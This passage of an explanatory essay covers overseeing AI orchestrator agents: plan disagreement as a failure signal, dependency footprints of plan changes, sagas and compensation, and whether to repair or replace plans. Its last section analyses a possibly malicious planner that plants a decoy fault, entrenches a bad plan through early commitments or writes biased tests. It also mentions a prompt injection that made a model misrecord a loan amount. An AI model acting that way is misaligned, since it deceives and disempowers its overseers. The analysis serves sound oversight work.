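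The study used AUROC to measure how well disagreement predicted failure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for disagreement was between 0.62 and 0.78, depending on the model. For the three models where Mehta also asked for a confidence rating, it was 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings.

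These scores still produce many false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, the best alarm caught 64% of the failures, but only 24% of the tasks it flagged were failures. If tasks had been flagged at random, about 18% would have been failures.

The table shows two ways of using three runs per question.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
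|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. Gemini gained only 1.2 points this way, even though it had the highest AUROC, 0.78. That AUROC came from counting the different sequences of actions Gemini took, so variation in its steps was more informative than variation in its answers.

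The main limit of disagreement as a signal is that it misses errors a model makes consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, the model followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's failures but only 25% of Llama's. A more consistent model makes fewer of the errors that disagreement can reveal, so disagreement misses a larger share of its errors.

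*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multi-agent system for data analysis. Over three runs, results varied on 21 or 22 tasks for two of the models and on only 7 for another, and most of the remaining failures happened every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias (the systematic part) and variance (the part that changes between runs), and disagreement between sampled plans measures only the variance.

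Part of the link between agreement and success comes from difficulty, since easy questions produce both. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to plans that no agent has executed. Mehta's best scores came from complete runs. Agreement on the action at the second step predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Bouchard and Chauhan likewise got an AUROC of at most 0.59 in a test that kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action. Someone comparing plans before dispatch also has no results from the agents, so these lower figures may be the better guide.

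### When failed runs agree

Agreement can even predict failure. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Agreement between each run and three resampled ones was often among the best predictors of success, with an AUROC of up to 0.87 when a language model judged the outcomes. But for GPT-4o mini on the phone company's tasks, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.34, so runs with more agreement were more likely to fail.

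That model succeeded on only 11% of those tasks. When most runs fail, two runs that agree have usually both failed, and a successful run differs from the rest. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 successes, but the same pattern could easily occur with an orchestrator on a job that is too hard for it.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate sets of trials agree on which remedy works best after a failure. They restarted 12 failed tasks from a saved state and tried three remedies: retrying, checking the result, and replacing the agent. They counted ties as shared wins. With GPT-5.6 Luna and one trial per remedy, the sets agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen remedy worked only 1.4% of the time. Every case of agreement was a tie in which all three remedies had failed. Success was low partly because of the setup,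 since more than half of the 864 trials across all three models failed when the model didn't follow the test's protocol.

By contrast, in a set of planning tasks where the remedies usually worked, agreement for GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of trials per remedy rose from one to four, while the success rate stayed at about 76%. The extra trials broke ties between remedies that were all fairly good.

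Xu and colleagues also proved that a record of winners isn't enough to determine how often the winners succeed. Suppose two remedies work 90% and 80% of the time. In one round, the chance that only the first works is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the second works is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Otherwise they tie. If the remedies instead work only 20% and 10% of the time, the chances are still 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Telling which pair works more often therefore requires the actual results, however many rounds there are.

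This quantity differs from agreement between sampled plans, but an overseer who compares plans before dispatch faces a similar problem. No plan has been run yet, so the overseer can't tell whether ten matching plans mean that the job is easy or that the planner always gets it wrong.

### What a disagreement alarm can catch

Some systems already use disagreement to decide whether to act. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), a model proposes several actions and predicts how much longer the task would take after each one. If the predictions conflict too much, the system takes none of the actions. Otherwise, it picks the one with the shortest predicted time.

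Such an alarm is more likely to catch a fault that the planner repeats less often. Let r be the share of the planner's drafts that contain the fault. If the current plan contains it and the overseer draws two more, the probability that at least one of the new drafts lacks the fault is 1 - r².

| Share of drafts with the fault | Chance that two redraws reveal a difference |
|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% |
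| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

Disagreement between drafts is therefore best at revealing slips, which another draw would probably have removed anyway. It can also reveal unclear requests. In Yagubyan's tests, the details that agents passed to their tools had an average similarity of 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks and 0.72 for the others. So when drafts for the database job disagree about how many addresses a customer can have, it may be sensible to ask the user, since the planner may have had no way of knowing.

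If every draft contains the early deletion, comparing drafts will show no disagreement about it, and drawing more won't help. This holds whether the cause is a false belief, a misleading note in the input or a deliberate choice. To catch the deletion, the overseer needs something outside the planner, such as a reference rate from other models, a rule against deleting before the trial run is checked, or a person who knows why the old copy matters.

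## How much finished work does a changed plan undo?

A rule or a reviewer may catch a fault in the plan only after the agents have started work. When the plan then changes, some of their finished work no longer fits, and the dependency graph shows which parts.

A subtask's footprint is the subtask itself and every subtask you can reach by following the arrows from it. The arrows from D, the report updates, lead to G and then H, so D's footprint is D, G and H.

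### The expected footprint

When a job starts, nobody knows which subtask will have to change, but the average footprint follows from the graph. Let n be the number of subtasks and R the number of ordered pairs in which a path of arrows leads from the first subtask to the second. Adding up the footprints of all the subtasks gives n + R, because each subtask counts once for itself and each pair adds one more. If every subtask is equally likely to change, the expected footprint is therefore

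(n + R) / n = 1 + R/n.

The table shows the count for the database job.

| Changed subtask | Subtasks that depend on it | Size of footprint | Work in the footprint (agent-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List the tables | 7 | 8 | 165 |
| B. Design the schema | 6 | 7 | 155 |
| C. Write the migration script | 3 | 4 | 85 |
| D. Update the reports | 2 | 3 | 45 |
| E. Write tests | 3 | 4 | 65 |
| F. Do a trial run | 2 | 3 | 45 |
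| G. Switch live traffic | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| H. Delete the old copy | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The second column adds up to R = 24, so the expected footprint is 1 + 24/8 = 4 subtasks, or half the plan. Measured in work, the average is 72.5 of the job's 165 agent-minutes.

The formula comes from *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), which checks it against direct counts on 600 random graphs. The paper applies it to actions that an agent has yet to carry out, but the derivation is the same for finished subtasks. The formula's value is smallest, at 1, when no subtask depends on any other. It is largest, at (n + 1)/2, when the subtasks form a single chain, where the first subtask has a footprint of n and the last has a footprint of 1. Splitting the subtasks into w separate chains of equal length lowers the value to (n/w + 1)/2. For eight subtasks, the value is 4.5 for one chain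 and 2.5 for two chains of four.

At 4, the database job is close to a single chain, even though three of its subtasks run in parallel, because A and B come before all the parallel work and G and H come after it.

Some subtasks may be more likely to change than others. If half of the changes concern the schema and the rest fall evenly on the other seven subtasks, the expected footprint rises to about 5.3. A resampled plan can also change several subtasks at once, and the overseer then has to count those subtasks and everything that depends on any of them. Their footprints usually overlap. For example, C and E have footprints of four subtasks each, but changing both affects only five, because both footprints include F, G and H.

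### Two changes at minute 70

Changing subtasks that no agent has started wastes no work, so the loss is only the part of the footprint that agents have already worked on. At minute 70 of the database job, subtasks A to E are complete and F is about to begin.

Suppose the overseer replaces B at that point because the schema allows only one address per customer. This discards 110 agent-minutes of work: 20 on B, 40 on C, 30 on D and 20 on E. The new B runs until minute 90, C until 130, F until 160, G until 170 and H until 175. The job was due to end at minute 115, so it finishes 60 minutes late. The delay is shorter than the discarded work because C, D and E run in parallel again.

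Now suppose the schema is fine but the overseer replaces D because the reports use the wrong format. G and H depend on D but haven't started, so only D's 30 agent-minutes are lost. The new D runs from minute 70 to minute 100, alongside the trial run. Both finish in time for G to start as planned, and the job isn't delayed.

How much work either change undoes depends on when someone notices the problem. These figures assume that the agents stop at once and that the new version takes as long as the old one.

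| Problem found at minute | Replacing B: work discarded | Replacing B: delay | Replacing D: work discarded | Replacing D: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 110 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | 90 | 30 | 30 |

The overseer can replace D as late as minute 70 without delaying the job, but each minute spent waiting to replace B delays the job by a minute.

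It also matters that the overseer uses the graph, rather than the order in which tasks finished, to decide what to undo. C finished after D, so a system that undid the most recent work first until it got back to D would also discard the migration script, which has nothing to do with the reports. That would waste 70 agent-minutes instead of 30 and make the job 40 minutes late.

### When the footprint is too large or too small

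Tewari treats the footprint as a worst case, because work built on an old result is still good if the new result can stand in for the old one. Suppose the corrected schema keeps every existing table and adds one for extra addresses. The reports still run and the tests still hold, although the tests need an extra case. Only the migration script has to change substantially, so the loss at minute 70 falls from 110 agent-minutes to about 60. If the agent rewrites the whole script, the job will still be 60 minutes late, because the script is on the critical path.

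The robot-planning system *LOGIV* (2026) separates the actions that a failure affects from those that need replacing. It keeps as many of the unfinished actions as it can and works backwards through them from the goal to find what the new actions must provide. If the combined plan fails a check, it replaces more of the old one, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) keeps the inputs and outputs of the changed part the same so that the rest of the plan can stay unchanged.

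*EviGraph* (2026), a system for automated research, uses a graph that runs from a hypothesis to an experiment, then a finding, then a claim. When one of these changes, its instructions require new versions of everything that comes after it in the graph, even where the old content looks plausible.

The cautious rule makes sense when you can't quickly test whether old work is still valid. For example, a claim can still read well after the experiment behind it has changed. But in the database job, running the old reports on the new schema would soon show whether they still work, so discarding them untested would be wasteful.

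The footprint can also be too small, because the graph contains only the dependencies that someone recorded. If D's agent copied a table name from C's draft script, D depends on C, but the plan has no arrow between them. Replacing C could then unexpectedly break the reports.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups agents' tool calls and makes their effects final together. The system relies on declarations of what each tool reads and changes. In a related experiment, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials when the declarations were too narrow. A log of what each agent actually read would therefore help check the planner's graph.

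### Effects outside the system

Replacing B at minute 70 wastes work but does no other damage, because the agents have produced only drafts that the overseer can delete. But later subtasks change things that other people rely on.

*Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from effects such as messages and network requests, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) makes a similar point about payments, which a system can record but can't undo. It can hold a payment back until the work behind it is safely stored, or compensate afterwards.

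Compensation leaves some effects of the original action in place. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still seen the charge, and a hotel may charge a fee for cancelling a room. In the database job, the company can compensate for switching live traffic by switching it back, as long as it also copies over the records that customers have changed in the meantime.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 as a way to run long database jobs. A saga divides a job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn and pairs each step with a compensation C1, C2, …, Cn. Each step takes effect as soon as it succeeds. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, then C2, then C1. It doesn't run C4, because a failed step is supposed to have no effect.

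*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents that book a trip. The steps are a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin.

When the steps form a graph instead of a list, the rule is to compensate for a subtask only after compensating for everything that depends on it. Suppose someone discovers the address problem at minute 110, just after G. The company has to switch live traffic back to the old database before taking down the new one. In the opposite order, customers would temporarily have no database.

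Undoing steps in reverse order of dependency isn't always enough. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) also restricts undoing a step while an effect that depends on it is still pending. If the command to switch traffic timed out, it may have worked anyway or may still take effect, so the overseer has to find out before taking down the new database.

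A basic saga undoes every finished step. That is reasonable if the whole trip falls through, but usually excessive when only part of a plan changes. At minute 70 of the database job, it would discard 120 agent-minutes of work, including the list of tables, even if only the reports were wrong. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM therefore records which operations depend on which, uses that record to choose the compensations, and replans only the affected part of the trip.

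### Tests of compensation

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, alongside four language models working alone. In one problem, friends are sharing cars to a wedding when an accident at 1 pm triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat, one of the friends, set off for the airport shortly after 1 pm, even though Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan.

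A planner that forgets finished work can waste it even when nothing in the task graph requires redoing it. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions outside the model, so a new plan has to start from what has already happened. Chang and Geng evaluated it by comparing example schedules, not success rates. Their test problems also involved no real bookings to cancel, so they are weak evidence about compensation, the reversal of completed actions.

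Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested cancellations more directly. Their software sits between an agent and its tools and handles a failure in four steps:

1. It looks up the failed call in a log of all the agent's tool calls and retries it if the error seems temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
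3. If that fails too, it reconstructs from the log what the agent has done and runs the compensations, starting with the actions that depend on others.
4. It tells the agent what went wrong and what it has undone.

The software needs a record that, for example, "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight" and requires the confirmation number from the booking. A developer can supply these pairs, or a language model can predict them.

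In the hardest test, an agent tried to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all the systems failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination, but three runs are too few to tell.

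In another test, Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its usual limits on a task with a fault that no plan could avoid. It went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. Repeated replanning can therefore undo far more work than any single footprint. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, though, so the original system might have behaved differently.

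If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That may be right for a search, but in the database job it is wrong for H, which has no compensation because nothing can bring the old copy back. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification.

### How often systems can undo their work

Few systems have any mechanism for rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session to the next, and only 27 of them included some form of rollback. That count includes correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect outside the system, which is the rarest of the three. The share is low partly because the survey also covers benchmarks and methods for managing memory, many of which have no outside effects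 to undo.

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026), who also worked on RAC, examined existing recovery mechanisms in 38 coding tools and other agent systems in practical use, and in 12 research systems. For the practical systems, 128 public reports described someone using a recovery mechanism in a real run. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. The outcome was unclear in the other 10. Rollback led to a full recovery in 1 of 15 reports.

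Most of these reports came from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks, so they don't show how often failures occur. One user of the coding tool Kilo Code found that its "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. This gap matters for an orchestrator because other agents do most of its work. A user of another tool, Aider, undid a bad edit and lost some of their own unsaved changes too.

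None of the 38 practical systems could compensate for what an agent had done in outside systems. Someone who changed the database job's plan after live traffic had moved would probably have to work out how to move the traffic back by hand.

### Subtasks that nothing can undo

If no later action can undo an effect, the only protection is to hold it back until the decisions behind it are final. Mohammadi and colleagues do this in Atomix. When an agent books a trip, the reservations go through immediately because the system can cancel them. Atomix queues the confirmation email and notifies the agent that the email is waiting. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

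Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email but the work behind it then failed or became invalid. Atomix sent none of the emails, whereas a system that relied on saga compensation sent 400. Both delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. But the protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled the emails as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

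Holding back effects also has limits when a plan includes several that can't be undone. If Atomix releases two emails and the second fails permanently, it can't recall the first and can only report which one went out.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that is stricter than RAC about missing compensations. Every step that changes anything must have either a compensation or a check it must pass first. H has no compensation, so it would need a check. Janus also writes each decision to a permanent log before acting on it. In 225 tests, Arslan killed the process partway through a job, and each time it resumed from the log and reached the same outcome as it would have without the crash. This is useful because a rollback that stops halfway could be worse than none.

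Arslan then tried Janus on 50 invented loan applications, with a lending limit of 5,000 euros. When the language model's instructions left out the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large. An agent without Janus paid all six, but Janus blocked them because a simple program compared each amount with the limit. In five further runs, Arslan made a step after the payment fail, and all five payments were refunded.

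The check covers only what the agent declares. One application contained a hidden instruction that made the model record a request for 40,000 euros as one for 4,000, which Janus would accept. In this experiment, Janus also relied on the agent's software to comply with a refusal. It can block an effect itself only when the agent's tool calls pass through it.

Arslan also found a fault in an earlier version of Janus, of a kind that could affect any system where plans change after approval. In a test, a person's approval of a payment of 100 also counted for a payment of 1,000,000, because Janus linked the approval to the attempt, not the amount. Janus now links an approval to the exact proposal. The same principle applies to H. If someone approves the deletion under a plan that checks the trial run first, and the orchestrator then draws a new plan, the approval should lapse.

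The plan for the database job has to be settled before H starts. Until then, the company can correct a schema that allows only one address per customer by redoing the work and perhaps switching traffic back. After H, agents cannot recover the extra addresses, because the new database never stored them and the old copy no longer exists.

A complete backup, unlike the ones in the case Antipov reported, would turn H into a subtask with a compensation. The company can also postpone H. No other subtask depends on it, so keeping the old copy for another week costs little more than the storage.

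## Should a doubtful plan be repaired or replaced?

If a fault turns up in the database job before the old copy is gone, the overseer can repair the plan or have a new one written. A repair usually saves more of the finished work, but it keeps the rest of a plan that is already in doubt.

### What an old plan is worth

Researchers in automated planning studied whether to repair or replace a plan long before language models could write plans, and they disagreed about the reasons for keeping an old one.

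Repairing a plan doesn't always save planning effort. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that adapting an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. They studied a simple form of planning in which each action requires some conditions and changes others, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Repairing a plan can be harder than replacing it if the planner has to keep as many old steps as possible, because it must work out which steps can stay as well as find a plan that works. For some problems, a program can quickly find a plan from scratch, but deciding whether a plan can keep a given number of old steps is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition. Reuse may still be faster on typical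 problems, and Nebel and Koehler accepted the extra effort where keeping the old steps is crucial.

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued that keeping the old steps is valuable in itself. They defined stability as the similarity between an old plan and its replacement. They measured the difference by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, so swapping one subtask for another counts as two changes. In their experiments, repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could also be faster. In one test domain, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

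A year earlier, Cushing and Kambhampati had argued that the usual reasons for preserving a plan depend on other agents being present. Once another agent has arranged its work around part of a plan, that part is a commitment. A new plan should keep the commitments, whether or not it otherwise resembles the old one.

*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) tested whether making a new plan similar to the old one is a good substitute for keeping commitments, using a simulated warehouse where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. In each of 48 problems, the same planner replanned in three ways: ignoring the old plan, keeping as many of its actions as possible, and keeping as many commitments as possible.

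Ignoring the old plan was orders of magnitude faster. The plans that kept the most old actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than the plans that ignored the old one. Other agents could be relying on the actions that had to change, and some of the actions that were kept no longer had the same effect. However, the test weighted all commitments equally and derived them all from routine events, such as a forklift holding a package, so it doesn't show how often repair breaks an important commitment.

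In the database job, suppose the company has told customers that the switch will happen at 10 pm. A patch that changes only the time of the switch would break that promise, but a new plan with five different subtasks would not, as long as the switch still happens at 10 pm.

### A threshold for repair

Tewari, whose footprint formula gives the expected reach of a change, combines these considerations in a model with three choices:

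| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Repair | V - Δ - c_R - σD_R |
| Replan | V - c_P - σD_P |
| Abandon | W |

V is the value of the best plan available from the current state, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. c_R and c_P are the value lost in making the repair and the new plan, including through delay. D_R and D_P count the changes each makes to the old plan, by the measure of Fox and colleagues, and σ is the loss each change causes to the people and agents who rely on the old plan. W is the value of giving up the goal or handing it to a person.

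Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that repair beats replanning when

σ(D_P - D_R) > Δ + c_R - c_P.

If the new plan makes more changes than the repair, repair is therefore better at any price above

σ* = (Δ + c_R - c_P) / (D_P - D_R).

Suppose a patched plan for the database job would take 20 agent-minutes more than the best new plan. Making the patch takes 1 minute and writing the new plan takes 3. The patch swaps one subtask and the new plan swaps five. Each swap counts as two changes, so the patch makes 2 changes and the new plan makes 10. The threshold is then (20 + 1 - 3) / (10 - 2) = 2.25 minutes per change. If the other agents and the overseer together spend more than 2.25 minutes reading, approving and adjusting to each change, the patch is the better choice.

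Tewari assumes that as the footprint grows, a repair takes more resources, causes more disruption and is lower in quality, while the resources needed for a new plan stay the same. Repair is therefore better up to a certain footprint size, and replanning is better beyond it. With the example values used for Tewari's figures, the threshold is about 32% of the plan if changes carry no penalty, and about 65% if each change carries a penalty of 0.25. If a new plan would be worth less than W, the agent should repair the old one as long as the repaired plan would be worth more than W, and otherwise abandon the goal.

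If making a new plan takes no resources, the two thresholds fall to 0% and 48%. More generally, when c_P and σ are both zero, repair beats replanning only if Δ + c_R is negative, which is impossible, so repair can at best tie. Tewari concludes that as the resources needed for planning approach zero, the only reason to keep a plan is the disruption that changing it would cause for others who rely on it.

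The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes that a new plan is certain to work. In an appendix, Tewari lets new plans fail with some probability, after which the agent abandons the goal. Setting σ and c_P to zero in those formulas shows that a repair that is sure to work is better whenever

Δ + c_R < (1 - q)(V - W),

where q is the probability that a new plan works. If q is 90% and success is worth 100 minutes more than giving up, a repair is worth making as long as it costs less than 10 minutes in effort and quality. This reason is weaker if the planner can simply try again after a failure.

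A penalty for changing the plan also favours repair only if it grows with the number of changes. If any change means that a person must review the whole plan again, as may well happen where approval lapses whenever a plan changes, the penalty is the same for repair and replanning and doesn't affect the choice. The warehouse results also suggest that a uniform penalty per change is too crude, because the plan with the fewest changes can break the most commitments.

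The model is purely theoretical. Tewari checked it with about 1.6 million computed cases, which tests the mathematics but not the assumptions about real agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible investments that the subject could affect.

### Repairing and replacing travel plans

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared the options on itineraries that had become impossible because a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. They used 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no valid itinerary existed, and the right response was to recognise this.

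The full replanner used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a solver to build a new itinerary, ignoring the old one. The repair method, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines it alongside other methods for repairing plans that split large tasks into smaller ones. IPyHOPPER finds the action that fails and replaces the part of the plan directly above it. If that doesn't work, it moves up a level and replaces a larger part. A third method had a language model edit the itinerary directly. The table shows the first and third methods with the language model that gave each its best results.

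| Method | Success, single | Edits, single | Success, compound | Edits, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Direct editing (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 88.6% | 1.0 | 75.5% | 2.2 |

On single disruptions, replanning and repair differed by one case in 500, but repair kept about 93% of the original itinerary, while replanning kept 65%. These percentages include only successful revisions.

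On the 200 trips with compound disruptions, replanning succeeded on eight more than repair. Both methods succeeded on 167 trips, only replanning on 19 and only repair on 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Tewari cites this lead as an example of replacement working better than repair when the damage is deep and the planner is strong, but it is weak evidence. The lead also depended on the language model, since replanning solved fewer compound cases than repair when it used DeepSeek (85.5%) or Qwen 3.8 Flash (84.0%).

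The two methods failed on different trips, which may be the more useful result. Together they solved 197 of the 200 compound cases. An overseer who can check whether an itinerary is valid could try repair first and replan only if repair fails. That would keep most of the original trip in the 178 cases where repair works and solve another 19 by replanning.

Repair was sometimes very slow. On compound disruptions, its median time was 2.3 seconds but its mean was 20.2 seconds, because 12 cases ran into the 300-second limit. The other cases took about 2.4 seconds on average, so switching to the replanner after ten seconds would probably have lost few successful repairs. The replanner had a median time of 4.5 seconds and finished 95% of cases within about 8 seconds.

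Making fewer edits does not always take less computation. With Gemini, direct editing made about one change per successful repair of a single disruption, but it used over 23,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per case, compared with about 1,400 for full replanning.

Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in their models, search limits and feedback, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing less of the plan. The disruptions were artificial, and the different kinds of compound disruption involved different trips. The replanner wasn't told to preserve the old itinerary, and it might have made fewer edits if it had been. None of the trips were already under way, whereas an overseer of the database job at minute 70 has 120 agent-minutes of finished work to consider.

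### Revisions that help and revisions that do damage

A planner that revises its plan partway through a job can use what the agents have learned so far. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites and could revise their plan once if a subgoal kept failing. The model chose whether to continue from the last successful subgoal or start over. With this revision, the success rate rose substantially for GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

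The revised plans worked better but were less like human-written ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. For plans in a formal planning language, the share of human steps missing altogether rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may come from the method, because a model that continued an old plan had to list only the steps still to do. But a plan that reflects how a website behaves may also look odd to someone who hasn't tried to use the site, so an overseer who judges a revised plan by how sensible it looks could reject an improvement.

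The experiment supports revision in general, but it didn't compare continuing with starting over. Planning wasn't the main obstacle, since GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with human-written plans.

Revising a plan can also break it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which one model checks a solution, another repairs it, and the cycle repeats. Let b be the probability that the current plan is sound. Let α be the probability that a repair fixes an unsound plan, and β the probability that it damages a sound one. Another repair then changes the probability of having a sound plan by

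(1 - b)α - bβ,

which is positive only if b is below α / (α + β).

A repairer that fixes 40% of unsound plans and damages 10% of sound ones should repair only plans that are less than 80% likely to be sound. If a program finds that a database plan deletes the old copy before the switch to the new one, the plan is certainly unsound and a repair can only help. If a weak checker flags a plan that is 90% likely to be sound, a repair lowers that chance to 85%.

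Wu and colleagues measured the damage from repair on school maths problems, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and deliberately unfavourable repair instructions. Accuracy fell from 70.0% on the first answers to 11.6% after five forced rounds of repair. In 55% of the problems, at least one repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the checker accepted 24% of those damaging repairs by majority vote. A more accurate checker didn't prevent the decline, but the loop repaired every answer in every round regardless of the checker's verdict.

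Under favourable conditions, five rounds of repair raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, so repair isn't always harmful. In the unfavourable setting, stopping the loop as soon as most of the checker's votes were positive avoided most of the damage and left accuracy at 69.0%. The models were small and several years old, and most tasks were maths or programming problems rather than plans for other agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

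In a related test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% by the sixth round after they switched to mismatched instructions. The accuracy of independent new attempts stayed between 47% and 85% throughout. Each repair starts from the latest version, so damage from one round carries into the next, whereas a new attempt starts without it.

Keeping a copy of the best version so far limits the risk. Wu and colleagues replaced the saved version only if the new one received at least five more of the checker's eight votes than the saved one. With Llama-3-8B, the checker could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3% under a more elaborate stopping rule, but only to 79.3% when the best version was saved. The five-vote margin also rejects some real improvements.

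Tewari gives another reason to limit repeated repairs. In an extended version of the model, each repair adds "patch debt", a lasting penalty for working with a plan full of earlier fixes. Once the debt is large enough, the agent should write a new plan even if the latest fault is small. This conclusion depends on the assumption that every repair makes the plan harder to work with, but a repair that simplifies the plan would make it easier.

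### When the planner itself is in doubt

None of these experiments involved a planner that might be working against the user, so what follows is inference. The undamaged part of a plan is worth keeping if the overseer trusts the planner. But an untrusted planner may have designed that part to make the job fail, and a repair would leave it in place.

Suppose the overseer finds the early deletion and moves it to the end. If the planner made an honest mistake, perhaps there is a 5% chance that the plan contains another serious fault. If it meant to destroy the records, the chance might be 50%, because it had reason to prepare a second route. With probability m that the planner is malicious, the repaired plan has another serious fault with probability

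0.05(1 - m) + 0.5m = 0.05 + 0.45m.

Suppose a new plan from a trusted but less capable planner would have a serious fault 15% of the time. Ignoring the work lost by replacing the plan, repair is better if m is below about 22%, and replacement is better above that. These invented figures show how the same fault can justify either a patch or a new plan, depending on what the overseer believes about the original planner. Investigating that planner's motives further is worth the effort only if the result could move m across the threshold.

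The calculation assumes that a different planner writes the new plan. If the suspect planner writes it, that planner still has the same aims and gets another chance to hide them.

Distrust of the planner also undermines Tewari's threshold. In the model, the case for repair is strongest when the damage is small, but a small repair keeps nearly all of the suspect planner's decisions and so leaves the most risk. Counting that risk against repair could make replacement the better choice for small faults as well as very large ones. A malicious planner might plant an obvious small fault, expecting the overseer to fix it and trust the rest.

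Another possible weakness is that a plan becomes more disruptive to replace as more agents rely on it. An orchestrator that wanted to protect a bad plan could start many subtasks early or announce dates to people outside the company. When the planner is suspect, some of the commitments that count in favour of keeping its plan may have been made to prevent its replacement.

Honest mistakes can also call for replacing the plan. If the orchestrator missed one dependency, adding it is probably enough. But if it misunderstood what the company wants from the new database, the same misunderstanding may have shaped the schema, the tests and the reports. Fixing only the part where the problem was first noticed could leave the others wrong.

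The overseer can also replace the remaining decisions without discarding all the finished work. At minute 70 of the database job, another planner can still redo the order, instructions and permissions for the trial run, the switch and the deletion. The finished schema, script and reports can stay if they pass an independent check.

The tests from E aren't independent, because the suspect orchestrator wrote the instructions for them. If it told the agents to leave out certain customers, the script could skip those records and the tests might not check for them. Comparing the copied records with the originals after the trial run, before H deletes the old copy, would reveal the missing records.

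## Can re-running a failed workflow show that the plan was at fault?

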